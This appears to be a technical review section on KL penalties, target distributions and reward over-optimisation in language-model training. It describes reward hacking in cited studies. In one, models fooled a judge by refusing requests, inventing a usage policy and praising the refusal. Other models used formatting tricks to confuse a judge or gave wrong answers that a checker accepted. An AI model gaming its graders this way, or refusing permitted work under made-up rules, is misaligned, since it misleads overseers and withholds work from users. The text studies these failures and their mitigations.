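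Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for training language models, and mention active inference among the frameworks that avoid collapse. They reason that maximising reward without the divergence fails, while a method that isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning gets comparable results by minimising a slightly different divergence. This is a good argument that the divergence is what preserves variety. But without the reward the target would be π₀, so the reward still has to supply all the information about which answers are better.

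### Does a preferred distribution bypass a bad reward?

The history question gives some support to Sajid and colleagues' claim that prior preferences bypass the problem of poorly specified rewards. A reward maximiser would give the false answer every time. A model that matches the target at β = 1 gives it 34% of the time, and giving it more often would not improve the match.

An agent can fully satisfy a target distribution, so it has no reason to push any one quantity without limit. If the target is answers of about 200 words, a model that writes 200 words has met it. A reward for each extra word would instead give the model a reason to keep writing. A reward that peaks at the right value would also work, as in the earlier example of driving speed, but the designer has to remember to include the peak. A target distribution also only gives this protection if the agent tries to match the distribution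 rather than maximise a score.

An agent matches a wrong target as closely as a right one. In the example, the model trained at β = 1 gives the false answer more than three times as often as the reference model does, which matches the target exactly. In general, if the reward model overrates an answer by e, the error multiplies that answer's odds against any correctly rated answer by exp(e/β). An error of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1, by 55 at β = 0.25 and by 22,000 at β = 0.1.

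A sharp target therefore behaves like a reward. The accurate answer's share rises from 30% in the reference model to 38% at β = 1, then falls to 5% at β = 0.25, even though the average reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the outcome departs further from the ideal as the reward error grows and the KL penalty shrinks. It also proves that combining several reward models reduces the problem, which is plausible because a false answer that gets a high score from one model may not get a high score from the others.

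Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach it. Failing to reach the target can also cause collapse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks in which every answer is either valid or invalid. The ideal model would keep the reference model's variety and drop only the invalid answers, but a neural network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. If β is small, training then favours a model that repeats a few valid answers over one that is varied but sometimes wrong, even though the KL penalty is meant to preserve variety. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

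Even a target that the model can reach may have little variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that targets tend to be concentrated when the penalty is weak or when all correct answers earn the same reward. The second result follows from the formula for π\*, because equal rewards leave the ratio between two answers' probabilities unchanged. If the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 9% and another 0.1%, the target keeps the ratio of 90 to 1 at every value of β.

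### When a small divergence allows a huge reward

The KL penalty can fail completely if a few answers have extremely high scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error and studies how the outcome depends on the error's distribution. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

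Suppose that under the reference model, a score above x has probability 1/x³, which is a heavy tail. A model could raise its average score by about 10 by producing a score of 1,000 one time in 100, which would add 0.15 nats of divergence from the reference model. Producing a score of a million one time in 100,000 would raise the average by the same amount but add only 0.0003 nats. By exploiting ever rarer and more extreme scoring errors, the model can reach any average score with almost no divergence, while nearly all its answers stay the same. With a light tail, where a score above x has probability exp(−x), either strategy would add about 10 nats.

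Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true quality. The history question shows why independence matters, since the reward model made its error on the worst answer.

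In the heavy-tailed case, reward and distribution are no longer equivalent. The sum Z is infinite for every β, so no target distribution exists. A designer who had to write down the probabilities would discover this, because they can't add up to 1, but writing only a reward and a penalty would not reveal it. Real answers have a limited length, so Z is always finite in practice, but a few answers with absurdly high scores could still dominate it.

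The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed safe in this respect. Their scores for thousands of random or generated texts mostly looked light-tailed. The researchers also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. If a language model produced the highest-scoring input 1% of the time, the KL divergence would be about 13 nats, but the average reward would rise by only about 0.02. They warn that the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

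### Over-optimisation in trained models

The evidence from trained models is mixed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports an early finding that explicit KL penalties let a model earn more reward for the same divergence but do not increase true reward. It adds that the penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large language model as the "gold" judge, standing in for what people really want. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores and then trained other language models to please the smaller judges. With judges that gave a score immediately, the models earned ever higher scores in training while the gold judge's scores eventually fell. They trained without a KL penalty by default, because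 they had not found that it improved performance. The formula for π\* suggests why a penalty may not help much. Even at β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000, so the target is still very sharp. (The training algorithm rescales the scores, so a unit is roughly one standard deviation among answers to the same prompt.)

Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned a trick that fooled even the gold judge, whose high scores made the problem seem solved. The models refused the request, made up a usage policy that prohibited it, and then added an assessment that praised the refusal. On a creative writing benchmark with a different judge, a small model using the trick beat the baseline about 90% of the time. A target learned from a judge thus includes the judge's blind spots, which other judges may share.

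In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found clearer benefits from the KL penalty. They trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. Either a simple rule checked each answer, or a small language model scored it after seeing the correct solution. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

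| Source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without a KL penalty, the larger model lost its ability to do maths. Ackermann and colleagues saw models produce excessive brackets and made-up formatting tags that confused the judge. The penalty prevented the worst of this, but it brought no benefit when a rule checked the answers, and it limited how much the smaller model improved. The penalty limits every change to the model, including useful ones. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) raises the same criticism and proposes penalising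 only changes in the distribution of the successful answers.

The last column shows gradient regularisation, which steers training away from solutions where a small change to the model's parameters would change the reward a lot, because errors in the reward often create such sharp peaks. It did best in all four cases without keeping the model close to π₀. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail if the reward model were wrong over a broad, flat region.

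They also tried periodically replacing the reference model with the current one. In theory, i rounds of this have the same optimal distribution as a single penalty of β/i. In practice, the two procedures can produce quite different models, and lowering β didn't work as well. On a summarisation task, one model's win rate against reference summaries was 62% with a fixed reference model and 78% with periodic replacement.

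*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines this gap between target and training in a model small enough that every probability could be calculated. The model learned 64 multiplication problems from a checker that accepted the right answer and certain wrong ones, so it could cheat by giving one of those wrong answers. Both kinds of accepted answer earn the same reward, so the target, the KL-penalised optimum, keeps the ratio of cheating to correct answers exactly as it was in the reference model.

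Actual training, which used no KL penalty, did change the ratio. At the start, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, this share fell to 2.5%, because rejections on the other problems trained the model to avoid that answer. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0%, varied widely between runs, and was far higher at a faster learning rate. A reward model's consistent errors may therefore be more dangerous than the same number of scattered ones.

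### Training methods that match a distribution

Some recent methods for training language models aim to match a distribution from the start. *FlowRL* (2025) trains a model to match a reward distribution instead of maximising reward, so that the model keeps several ways of solving a problem. It trains an extra network to estimate the normalising constant Z. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that replacing this network's output with random noise did no harm, so they estimated Z from the sampled answers instead. Their version was stable enough for models with up to 235 billion parameters. Their 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2048 on the competitive programming site Codeforces, 144 points above the *FlowRL* model of the same size.

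These gains are real, but they don't show whether the method helps when the reward is wrong, because they come from maths and coding tasks, where programs can check answers fairly reliably and a model has less to exploit. The theory also gives no reason to expect protection from wrong rewards. Liu, Xu and colleagues show that their method, in its basic form, has the same ideal solution as the KL penalty: the reference model multiplied by the exponential of the scaled reward. If the reward model overrates a false answer, the ideal solution produces that answer equally often under both methods.

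*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising expected reward and argues that a KL penalty only opposes it. The paper instead divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. For the history question, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the accurate answer would have a probability of one third and the false answer two thirds, so the model would keep some variety but still give the false answer most often.

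Correcting the target during training is more promising. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, scores kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually fell. Certain habits that earned higher scores spread to most answers, and even to the trained models' private reasoning, which the reward model didn't score.

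Their system, Dynalize, has a language model periodically read samples of the answers and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every new answer. This allowed longer training and gave better results, and it still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits Dynalize had found. The penalties are deducted from the reward, but a designer could equally use them to lower the probabilities in a target distribution. Dynalize depends on a language model to recognise what has gone wrong, and that model might miss a trick like the invented usage policy.
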